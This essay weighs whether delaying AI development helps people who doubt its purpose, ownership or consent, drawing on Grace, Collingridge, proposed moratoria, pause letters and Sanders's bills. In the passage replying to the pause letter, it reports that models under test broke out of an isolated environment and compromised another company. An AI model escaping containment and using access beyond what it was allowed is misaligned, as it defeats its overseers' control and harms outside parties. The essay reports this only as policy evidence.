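# Whether slowing AI development is valuable when its direction is morally doubtful

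## What slowing means, and what it is to doubt a project's direction

Most proposals to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on safety. Their supporters think that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that engineers need time to catch up. Some people doubt that AI development would end well even if every system did exactly what its makers intended, because they object to its purpose, to the values developers build in, or to not having been asked. It is less obvious how slowing would help these people, since a project can slow down and keep the same purpose.

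Suppose a translator believes AI development is leading to a world where a few companies own most of the work people used to do for pay. Someone offers her a two-year delay and nothing else, and she has to say what it is worth. Systems that would have arrived in 2028 will arrive in 2030, and the same companies will build them for the same customers.

She keeps her income for two more years, which is worth something even if 2030 then looks just as 2028 would have. This is the gain from postponement, the value of a harm coming later but otherwise unchanged. The offer is worth more if there is some chance that she and other people will use the two years to change who owns the systems or what the systems are for. That extra value is the gain from correction. She should also subtract something for the people the systems would have helped in 2028, who now have to wait.

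In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, remembers asking supporters of a pause in 2023 much the same question: "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought then that they had no good answer. His own answer now is mostly alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. The translator can't give that answer, because she objects to what the developers intend.

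### Speed and direction

Slowing means any measure that makes AI capabilities arrive later than otherwise. A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as training models above a given level, and a moratorium is a pause that a law imposes or many parties agree on. Pacing limits the speed of development without stopping it. Direction is what a project aims at, whom it serves and what values it builds in, as distinct from its speed. Redirection is a change in a project's aims, beneficiaries or methods, at whatever speed.

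The speed and direction of AI development can change separately. A government could halve the speed at which companies train new models without changing their owners, customers or purposes. It could also make the companies hand their models to a public trust without delaying any training runs.

In practice, many measures both slow AI development and redirect it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts counts three kinds of measure as slowing: lowering the speed of progress in general, for instance through reduced funding; moving people and money from riskier work to other work; and halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. If researchers leave large general models for narrow medical ones, general capabilities arrive later and the researchers build something different, so a person who wanted only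 slowing or only redirection gets both.

The difference between pausing and pacing matters in current disputes. Amodei writes that pacing does not mean a halt to training. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagrees with him in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want to prepare the means of slowing but are not asking anyone to change speed yet.

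### Three doubts about direction

The translator doubts the aim of AI development. She thinks that if it succeeds, it will replace human work and concentrate power, and that this is bad. Developers say they don't want this. OpenAI commits in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) to empowering people broadly rather than seeing power concentrated among a few, and states in *Introducing AI Futures* (2026) that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* (2026) takes its headline from the vision that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out for the company. She can believe all of this and still doubt the project's direction, because direction includes whom a project serves in fact, and companies competing for customers may replace a great deal of human work without anyone choosing that as a goal.

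She needs the two years to gain bargaining power. Suppose her union wants a law that gives translators a share of the income from systems trained on their work. The union has to recruit members, find allies in parliament and win a vote. More study of whether the aim is wrong wouldn't help it much. If the vote fails, she gets only a postponement.

Another person may welcome AI that does most of the world's work and still not know what values it should have. A current example is the question of how much authority people should hand over to AI systems. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees have come to think that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people, rather than fight to keep control. Others strongly dispute this, and Amodei has rejected the idea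 that people should surrender free will to AI and has disputed the reporting. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such disagreement among people close to the technology suggests that the question is not settled.

Here the time should go to argument, small trials of different arrangements, and long conversations among people who disagree. A fast campaign like the translators' could even do harm if it fixed in law an answer that people would have dropped after another year of thought.

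A project's direction can also be doubtful because the people it affects haven't consented to it. Suppose a company wants to build a data center for medical AI beside a small town, and the center will use the town's water and electricity. The residents may think medical AI is good and have no objection to its values, but still object that nobody asked them. They are one of the affected groups, which are people who bear a project's effects without deciding on it. Many workers and the people who label data for AI companies also belong to these groups. Slowing the project helps the residents if the time is used to ask for their consent, through hearings, a vote, or terms they are free to refuse. Careful reflection by the developers doesn't meet their objection, and neither does a good result.

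Developers accept some of this. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Altman thinks social choices, not the wishes of some companies, should steer AI's direction, and Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. But a say over how AI is used is weaker than consent, because people who can consent can also refuse, and a say over use doesn't cover whether companies build it.

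One person can hold all three doubts, but what answers one may not answer the others. The town might vote for its data center while the translator still thinks the aim is wrong. Which doubt a pause is meant to answer also affects how it should end. Every pause needs a lifting condition, which is what has to happen before it ends, such as a safety proof, a law, public consent or the arrival of a set date. The translator's two years end on a date. A pause that ended with a safety proof would give the residents nothing they asked for. OpenAI's *Our principles* mentions periods in which the company would work with governments and others to solve serious "alignment, safety, or societal problems" before going further, which sounds like a broader condition. But a societal problem has no agreed test, so a great deal would depend on who decides that it is solved.

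### Doubt and certainty

A person who doubts a project's direction may want time to find out whether it is wrong, which a person who is already sure doesn't need. Grace's list of technologies that people have held back includes an example of each case. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to join genetic material from different organisms were unsure how dangerous their experiments were, so they organised a moratorium and then resumed under guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Governments banned biological weapons without first seeking time to study whether such weapons might be a good idea.

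When a direction is doubtful, waiting can have option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. It has this value only if people learn something while they wait and can still act on it. People who already know that a direction is wrong don't need time to find that out, so a delay helps them only if it postpones the harm or gives opponents time to grow strong enough to stop the project.

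Most people are somewhere in between, and there is no agreed level of confidence at which doubt becomes knowledge. This probably explains some of the disagreement about slowing. Two people can agree completely about what a pause would do and still value it differently, because one is 60 per cent sure the direction is wrong and the other is 99 per cent sure.

### Lock-in and the Collingridge dilemma

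Whether people can still act after a delay depends on lock-in, a state that is very hard to reverse once reached. Grace uses the term more narrowly, to mean using powerful technology to ensure that specific values stably control the future. A milder case would be a country whose hospitals, courts and power stations all run on one company's models.

Lock-in puts a deadline on the translator's plans. If people could change the ownership of AI as easily in 2035 as in 2029, she would lose little by turning down the delay. But if the change becomes nearly impossible once the systems arrive, a two-year delay gives her two more years to achieve it. This assumes that lock-in comes with the new systems. It may instead come from contracts, data centers and habits, which can keep building up while training is paused. In that case, a pause delays the capabilities but not the lock-in.

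People who want to go faster appeal to lock-in too. They fear that if they slow down, a rival will finish first and lock in worse values. Grace modelled this situation in a simple spreadsheet with two competing developers. In one version, AI that its makers have failed to align has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival puts everything into speed and is also more likely to lock in something terrible. The cautious developer still does best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of finishing first, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival. Grace says her models probably aren't very good. She claims only that the best speed depends on several numbers nobody knows well, which the example supports.

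David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a related difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology, and he thought this seldom happens. Change is easy early on, when nobody knows what the effects will be, but it has become slow and expensive by the time the effects are plain. His example, as Croy (1996) recounts it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they could not foresee the air pollution. Today the pollution is obvious, but changing the car means changing many other things that have come to depend on it. In its account of the dilemma, the law-review article *Social Control of Technological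 Risks* also notes that people with an interest in a technology gather around it and obstruct control.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo. He did not think better prediction would solve the problem. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that without some prediction nobody can tell how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution, because people lacked the foresight and the instruments. Croy thinks that many technologies, perhaps most, lie between complete ignorance and complete rigidity, and that slow development is justified where experience allows people to predict the dangers reliably. If he is right, the case for slowing AI gets stronger as evidence of its effects comes in, though AI also becomes harder to change in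 the meantime.

Slowing lengthens the period in which a technology is easy to change, but it does not remove the dilemma. The extra time is useful only if people learn something from it, and much of what they need to learn comes from watching the technology in use. Amodei makes a similar point about alignment when he compares work on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. People may therefore learn more from a pause on training new models, with the old ones still in use, than from a delay of everything, because they would see the effects of today's systems before stronger ones arrived. The drawback is that today's systems would become more embedded in the economy in the meantime.

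### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

Until this year the translator's offer was close to a thought experiment. Lotz reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Altman and Brockman echoed his concerns the same day. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he writes that developers need to steer in the right direction and also slow down enough to do so safely, while campaigners for a pause want much more. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might leave much less time to change course. Power in Washington is about to shift, and Lotz describes growing calls there for new restrictions. Some extra time now looks possible.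 The developers mean to use it largely for safety, and people who doubt the direction have to decide what they would do with it.

There are four main positions on slowing AI development when its direction is in doubt. Some hold that delay is valuable because it gives people time to change course. Others hold that people should redirect or end a wrong project, and that delaying it does not resolve the problem. Opponents of slowing hold that delay itself wrongs people, above all those who would have benefited sooner. The leading developers, among others, hold that the world should slow AI development only as much as is needed to steer it.

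The positions part on five questions:

- Does postponing a harm make it smaller?
- Does AI progress catch up after a pause, so that the time won disappears?
- Does people's moral judgement improve during a delay?
- Did earlier moratoria help the public to organise, or did they leave the matter to experts?
- Are people organising around AI now, and is it having any effect?

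## The case that delay buys time to change course

Supporters of delay think that people settle a project's direction gradually while it is under way, and that extra time would let more people take part in those decisions and make better ones. The delay doesn't have to be permanent. Grace wrote in 2022 that people probably couldn't avoid human-level AI forever, and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, but she still thought the effort could be worthwhile.

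### What a year could buy

Grace points out that a year's delay gives the world about eight billion extra person-years before the new systems arrive, so people would need to use only a tiny fraction of that time well. If one person in a million worked full time on changing the direction of AI, that would come to 8,000 person-years. During the year, governments that refuse to cooperate may also change their minds or lose office. Public opinion can move fast when new evidence comes in, as it did in February 2020, and people who have won one year's delay may use it to win another. Grace was writing about extinction, but the extra time and these changes would also help the translator's union.

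Grace suspects that many people dismiss slowing AI because they treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. She also sees a double standard among people who feared AI. They spent a decade and a half on the very hard technical problem of making it safe, yet many of them dismissed slowing it almost without discussion.

She uses her list of held-back technologies to show that slowing is possible. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although a country that did might gain an advantage. As far as she knows, governments never explicitly agreed on this. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. These cases are good evidence that people can slow a valuable technology, but weaker evidence that they benefit from doing so, since the vaccine ban may have led to many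 deaths.

Grace also argues that officials don't need to understand a technology to slow it, because obstructing something takes less knowledge than making it run well. That seems right, but it shows only that they could get the benefits of delay itself. Changing what AI is for takes a good deal of understanding, and officials without it could slow AI for years and still not know what changes to ask for.

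Besides her spreadsheet of two competing developers, Grace answers the fear of a faster rival with some simpler games for two players, each of whom either builds the technology or passes. In an ordinary arms race, building costs one unit and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so building is the better move whatever the other player does. If any building at all destroys everything, nobody has a reason to build. Her third game lies in between. Building destroys everything half the time, and the rest of the time the players are back in the arms race. The expected payoffs then look like this (the first player's come first):

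| | Other player builds | Other player passes |
|---|---|---|
| **First player builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **First player passes** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both choose not to build. If we keep Grace's payoffs but change the odds, building is always the better move when the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and never when it is above 90 per cent. Grace is open about having made her numbers up. She uses them to argue that people can't assume they are in an arms race.

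This helps people who fear extinction more than it helps people who only doubt the direction. If the translator is right, AI will work well and make its owners rich, so each company gains by building it, as in an ordinary arms race. She can't rely on the companies' fear of the outcome to hold them back, so she needs a law or a strong social norm. Grace thinks norms can do a lot here, because people often avoid what those around them would condemn, even without a treaty.

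### Why the first direction matters

Some supporters of care over speed argue that it would be worthwhile even if AI posed no risk of extinction, because AI could lead to many different futures and the systems people build first influence which one they get. Each generation of systems shapes the next, so if the first machines to match human ability were copies of human brains, later events would probably go very differently than if they were language models like today's. People who put speed first take whichever future they can reach soonest, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be the best one.

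A good outcome from AI can still be a loss if people could have had a much better one by waiting a little. This is a stronger claim than saying that AI might go wrong. It also fits doubts about the direction of AI development, because it concerns where a project leads when everything works.

Critics ask how going slower makes people more careful, and some see no evidence in the history of technology that speed and good outcomes conflict. The usual answer is only that more time lets people compare more designs, and first designs are seldom the best. Most people, for example, still type on a keyboard layout that its inventors chose under early constraints. Something similar could happen in AI research if a generation of students learns only about large language models, because few people would soon be able to teach anything else. But a pause on training new models wouldn't stop those students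 from taking the same courses. The argument works only where early choices are hard to undo and the delay stops people from making them.

Some critics accept all this but think further waiting would gain little once a decent outcome is likely. They also worry that governments would need dangerous powers to enforce a long delay.

### Giving democracy time

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill meant to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Sanders thinks that Congress is far behind in understanding what AI will do, and that a handful of billionaires shouldn't make decisions that reshape the economy and democracy.

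The U.S. Senate's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers, including projects already under way. A site counts as an AI data center, whatever its power capacity, if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the draft doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each take at least 20 kilowatts. Existing data centers could keep running, and companies could keep training models in them.

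The findings at the start of the bill are largely statements by the industry's own leaders. Six of the ten warnings are at least partly about jobs, including Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar workers within one to five years. Another is about surveillance, and in another Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes people out. The sponsors then list industry leaders and scientists who have called for regulation or a pause.

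The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that do three main things and one of those laws expressly ended it. First, federal officials would have to review and approve AI products before companies release them, to make sure they are safe and don't threaten working families, civil rights or the future of humanity. Second, workers would have to benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth. Third, new data centers would have to meet conditions such as creating union jobs and not raising electricity bills, and the communities around them would gain the power to reject them.

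A moratorium on new data centers that lasts until Congress protects workers gives the opponents of AI's present direction something to bargain with. A company that wants to build a data center has a reason to support that protection, whereas it could simply wait if the moratorium ended on a set date. The company could also lobby Congress to repeal the moratorium, though, which would take only one ordinary law.

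During the delay, the bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages, jobs, and deals with utilities and governments. Residents often need this kind of information before they can decide whether to accept a data center.

Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber and that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected a moratorium. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said he wouldn't help hand the lead in AI to China. The sponsors had tried to address this worry by including a ban on exporting AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, but that wouldn't stop a country that makes its own chips.

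### What would end the delay

Other proposals for delay set very different conditions for ending it. The best known is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. It objected to "unelected tech leaders" deciding whether to automate away all the jobs, a concern about consent and purpose. But the work it proposed for the pause was mostly on safety. Developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, while developers and policymakers worked on regulators, liability rules and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The pause could end after six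 months even if none of this work was finished.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute dropped the fixed period. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, with religious leaders and public figures from the left and right.

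The second condition requires public agreement even if every scientist is satisfied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, quotes its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complaining that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK. The institute polled Americans and found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. These results don't show that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, as the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded, because a person can want regulation and still want their country to get there first. The signatories also didn't say what would count as buy-in, or whether it has to come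 from every country or only from those building these systems.

The longest proposed delay comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should first build an "Off Switch", the means to stop AI development, and eventually halt the most advanced work until researchers have justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. They think the halt could last decades.

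*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing). That is about a quarter of the computation needed to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

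The coalition would also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 59,000 times less in ten years, so a limit on computing alone would do little to restrict AI capability. People could still use today's AI and build narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so they could keep learning from AI in use.

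One proposal calls for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and a five-year pause might not be enough. It adds that even if alignment turned out to be easy, leaders would probably want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. Its main draft conditions for resuming development are a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success, an established consensus that the field's methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to carry on the development. Progress on unemployment and concentrated power is optional, something world leaders "may also wish" to require.

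It isn't clear how much such a halt would help with direction. Barnett and Scher compare it with three other paths and rate its risk of a bad lock-in as middling, the same as for a world with light regulation like today's. They rate a halt much better than today's path on loss of control and misuse, but a person who doubts the direction may care most about lock-in. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but think the present course is far worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. A halt would leave time to set up better ways of governing superintelligence.

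The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wanted to stop the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and "keep them under democratic control". PauseAI (2025) kept this condition but applied it to the most powerful general AI systems, without naming a model.

Two leaders of the group's American branch, Elmore and De Simone, go further. They describe a superintelligence that does just what people want and makes such good decisions that people let it write their laws and plan their future, until humans become something like a domesticated species. So they regard alignment as necessary but not sufficient for resuming development. They also want plans for mass job loss, assurance that neither private companies nor single nations will control the technology, and broad consent, for instance through a global referendum. Before development resumes, people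 would also need to compare the likely results of building superintelligence with those of never building it. This is the only one of their conditions that lets people reject the aim itself.

| Proposal | What would stop | Safety conditions for lifting | Conditions on purpose, power or consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None binding; the pause lasts at least six months | None binding |
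| Future of Life Institute, Statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control | Strong public buy-in |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research toward superintelligence | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse, a monitored global project | Optional: unemployment, concentration of power |
| PauseAI, 2025 | Training the most powerful general systems | Knowing how to build them safely | Democratic control |
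| U.S. Senate bill, 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Federal approval of AI products before release | Shared gains, protection of jobs, a local right to refuse |

The Act has the most detailed conditions on purpose and consent, and it is the only one of the five that would let people check whether they had met most of the conditions by reading the statute book. The translator would get some of the protection she wants, and the residents beside the planned data center could turn it down, but neither would get a vote on whether AI should replace human work at all. The person who is unsure what values AI should have would get little from the Act and rather more from Elmore and De Simone's list, but it would be hard to say when people have thought carefully enough about that question.

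### Signing without expecting a pause

The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development didn't produce one. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, counted more than 30,000 signatories after a year, but companies went on to train more powerful models. The Guardian (2023) reported that Tegmark, who organised the letter, had not expected it to stop the companies.

For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories of the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, within weeks of its publication. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause when they signed, and more than a few doubted that it was realistic or even the right step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he disagreed with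 almost every line of the letter. Most respondents did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about, and worried more about things like misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power.

Some people who signed the letter calling for a moratorium did so to influence others. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought they would make a difference and a thousand signatures would not. The researcher Joe Kwon said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

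The sample is small and self-selected, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Still, it suggests that a call for delay can be useful before any delay begins. The usual argument is that a pause gives people time to organise, but these signatories hoped that asking for a pause would prompt people to organise. Sanders quotes both the letter and the later Statement in the findings of his bill, which is a little evidence that it worked. But this also weakens the case for delay itself, because people may not need a pause to organise if a failed demand for one is enough.

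### Who would use the time

To show that a delay would help correct AI's direction, its supporters have to say who will use the time and what they will do that they wouldn't have done anyway. Grace's figure of eight billion person-years doesn't settle this, because it includes everyone's time, including that of the companies and investors who like the present direction and who may be better organised and have more money to spend on keeping it.

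The proposals differ on who would use the extra time. Under the 2023 letter, much of it would go to the developers, who would write safety protocols with outside experts. That makes sense if the problem is safety, but less if the problem is what the developers want. Scher and colleagues would give the time mainly to alignment researchers, and governments, led by the United States and China, would decide whether to lift the halt. Elmore and De Simone want everyone to take part, but nobody has yet set up anything like a global referendum. People in affected groups who already organise, for instance to vote on local data centers, are perhaps the clearest candidates to use the time, and the Act at least would give them a veto.

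Most of the work under the Act would fall to Congress, which by Sanders's own account is far behind. The bill sets no deadline for Congress to pass the laws that would lift the moratorium. If Congress never passed them or repealed the moratorium, the delay would become a permanent ban on new AI data centers.

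## The case that a wrong project should be redirected or ended, not delayed

Some people who object to the direction of AI development think asking for a pause is a mistake. They argue that a company building the wrong thing should build something else or stop. Asking only for a two-year delay, in their view, concedes most of the argument because it accepts that the company may eventually build the same thing.

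Critics who want a wrong project redirected or ended argue that a pause accepts the project's aim, because it determines only when developers may continue. They add that systems already sold go on doing harm during the pause, and that the same owners then resume work with the same customers and investors to satisfy. Since campaigns have limited time, money and public attention, these critics think they should spend them on what AI is for and who owns it.

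Some people who accept this reasoning want to keep the technology but change its aims or its owners, while others want to end at least part of the project permanently.

### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. Three days after the letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, responded in a statement on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), the research group Gebru founded. They agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them.

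Their main complaint was that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. Companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale to make products that profited very few people, synthetic media was spreading, and power was gathering in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" let companies off too lightly by shifting responsibility to the machine.

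The authors also denied that AI was on a fixed path where "our only choice is how fast to run". They argued that its path depended on decisions companies make for profit, which regulation could change. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' output. They wrote that artists, gig workers, immigrants and the people who filter disturbing output should have a say, and that neither technology executives nor academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should decide for them.

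This is a good reason to ask for more than a pause, but a weak reason to oppose one. A government could require disclosure and halt training at the same time, and the statement's signatories don't claim that a halt would make the harms worse. They object mostly to the letter's account of the danger, and part of that objection is less convincing now than in 2023, when they called the risks from powerful AI hypothetical. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, the AI company where Mitchell worked when she signed the statement. But their complaint about power doesn't depend on AI being weak and, if anything, gets stronger as the systems become more powerful.

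### Changing what AI is for and who decides

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make an economic case for redirecting technology in *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of technology over the past thousand years. They argue that new technology doesn't automatically make workers better off. Whether it does depends on what people choose to build, and powerful people usually make that choice.

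Much of their argument depends on the difference between what an average worker produces and what one more worker would add. Suppose ten translators at an agency produce 100 documents a week, and an eleventh would add ten more. The agency then buys a system that drafts everything, so two people can check 200 documents a week, which is all its customers want. Output per worker has risen from 10 documents to 100, but a third checker would add almost nothing, so the agency has no reason to hire one or to raise wages. If it had instead bought a tool that let its translators take on technical manuals they couldn't handle before, an extra translator would have been worth more, and the agency might have hired more.

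Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to subsidise tools that complement workers instead of replacing them. They also propose tax reform, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than equipment and software, which rewards companies for automating. They want to break up the largest technology companies and strengthen workers' organisations, since employers don't have to share the gains with people who can't bargain. None of this requires delaying AI, and a subsidy for good translation tools might make them arrive sooner.

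Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, put more weight on who controls the technology. They work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In an overview reprinted by the Social Science Research Council, they write that AI is not only something people use but is also "being used on us". A job applicant, for example, doesn't choose the software that sorts her application. They think the push to put AI into everything gives technology companies power well beyond what their wealth brings. Their plan relies on unions, local campaigns, and rules requiring companies to show that a product is harmless before releasing it.

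The residents beside the planned data center complain that nobody asked them, and neither the book nor the report would fully satisfy them. Pull the Plug, a British campaign, comes closer. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the group wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about how companies develop AI. The article adds that climate campaigners have often asked for such assemblies and rarely got far.

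### What a halt on training leaves untouched

Suppose a government halts the training of new frontier models, the most capable general systems, for two years and changes nothing else. Companies may still use and sell their existing models.

| | What continues during the halt | What the halt stops or delays |
|---|---|---|
| **Data labelling** | Companies hire people to sort and grade material for existing and smaller models, on the same terms | Labelling for new frontier models, and the pay for it |
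| **Workplace monitoring** | Employers track keystrokes, calls and delivery times | Very little |
| **Face recognition** | Police and border agencies use it, and companies improve it, since it needs far less computing power | Very little |
| **Layoffs** | Employers replace people with today's models and get better at doing so | Layoffs that only more capable models would make possible |
| **Concentration of power** | The same companies own the leading models | Any further power that stronger models would give them |

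A halt on frontier training would do almost nothing for most of the people in the 2023 statement. The statement mentions women forced to wear specific clothing, which probably refers to Iran, where an official said in 2022 that the government would use face recognition to enforce its dress rules. A halt wouldn't hinder that. Data labellers might even be worse off, because they would lose some work and the remaining work would be no safer or better paid.

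A halt on training would delay some of the harm the translator fears, but not all of it. Her agency may already use one of today's models for first drafts and pay her less to correct them, and it could keep doing so throughout the halt. But she also fears a future model whose drafts need no correcting, and the halt does delay that. If most of the harm she expects comes from systems that don't exist yet, the halt would delay most of it.

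Much of the disagreement between redirectors and supporters of a pause probably comes from their concern with different harms. Gebru and her colleagues were thinking mainly of harm from systems already in use, which a halt on training would do little to prevent. A law against police use of face recognition, for example, would work much better and wouldn't delay any frontier model. Grace and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are thinking of harm from future systems, which no rule about today's products would prevent.

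### Ending part of the project

Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants governments to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. It warns of human extinction and also of mass unemployment, which could follow even if the systems work as intended. Its members use nonviolent civil disobedience and have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed that Congress permanently ban superintelligence. They changed their definition of it within three weeks. Their first summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill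 on 23 September, their press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill's text has much the same definition but also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

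The change matters to anyone worried about jobs. The first wording would have banned a system that did most mental work as well as people do. The later wording could allow such a system as long as it didn't do the work better than people and couldn't overpower them. Employers could then use it to replace most of their office staff.

A person who breaks or tries to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. A new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

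The bill also includes a pause. Stan reports that work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop at once and could resume when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That threshold is ten times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. After the pause, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

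The argument against pauses made by people who want to redirect AI applies to this pause too. It would end when the government is ready to check that AI is safe, and the same companies would then apply for charters. The sponsors' summaries list no measures on jobs, wages or ownership. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. So he and Sanders would use this bill to end one branch of the project and regulate the rest for safety, but not to redirect it. Sanders addresses redirection in his data center bill.

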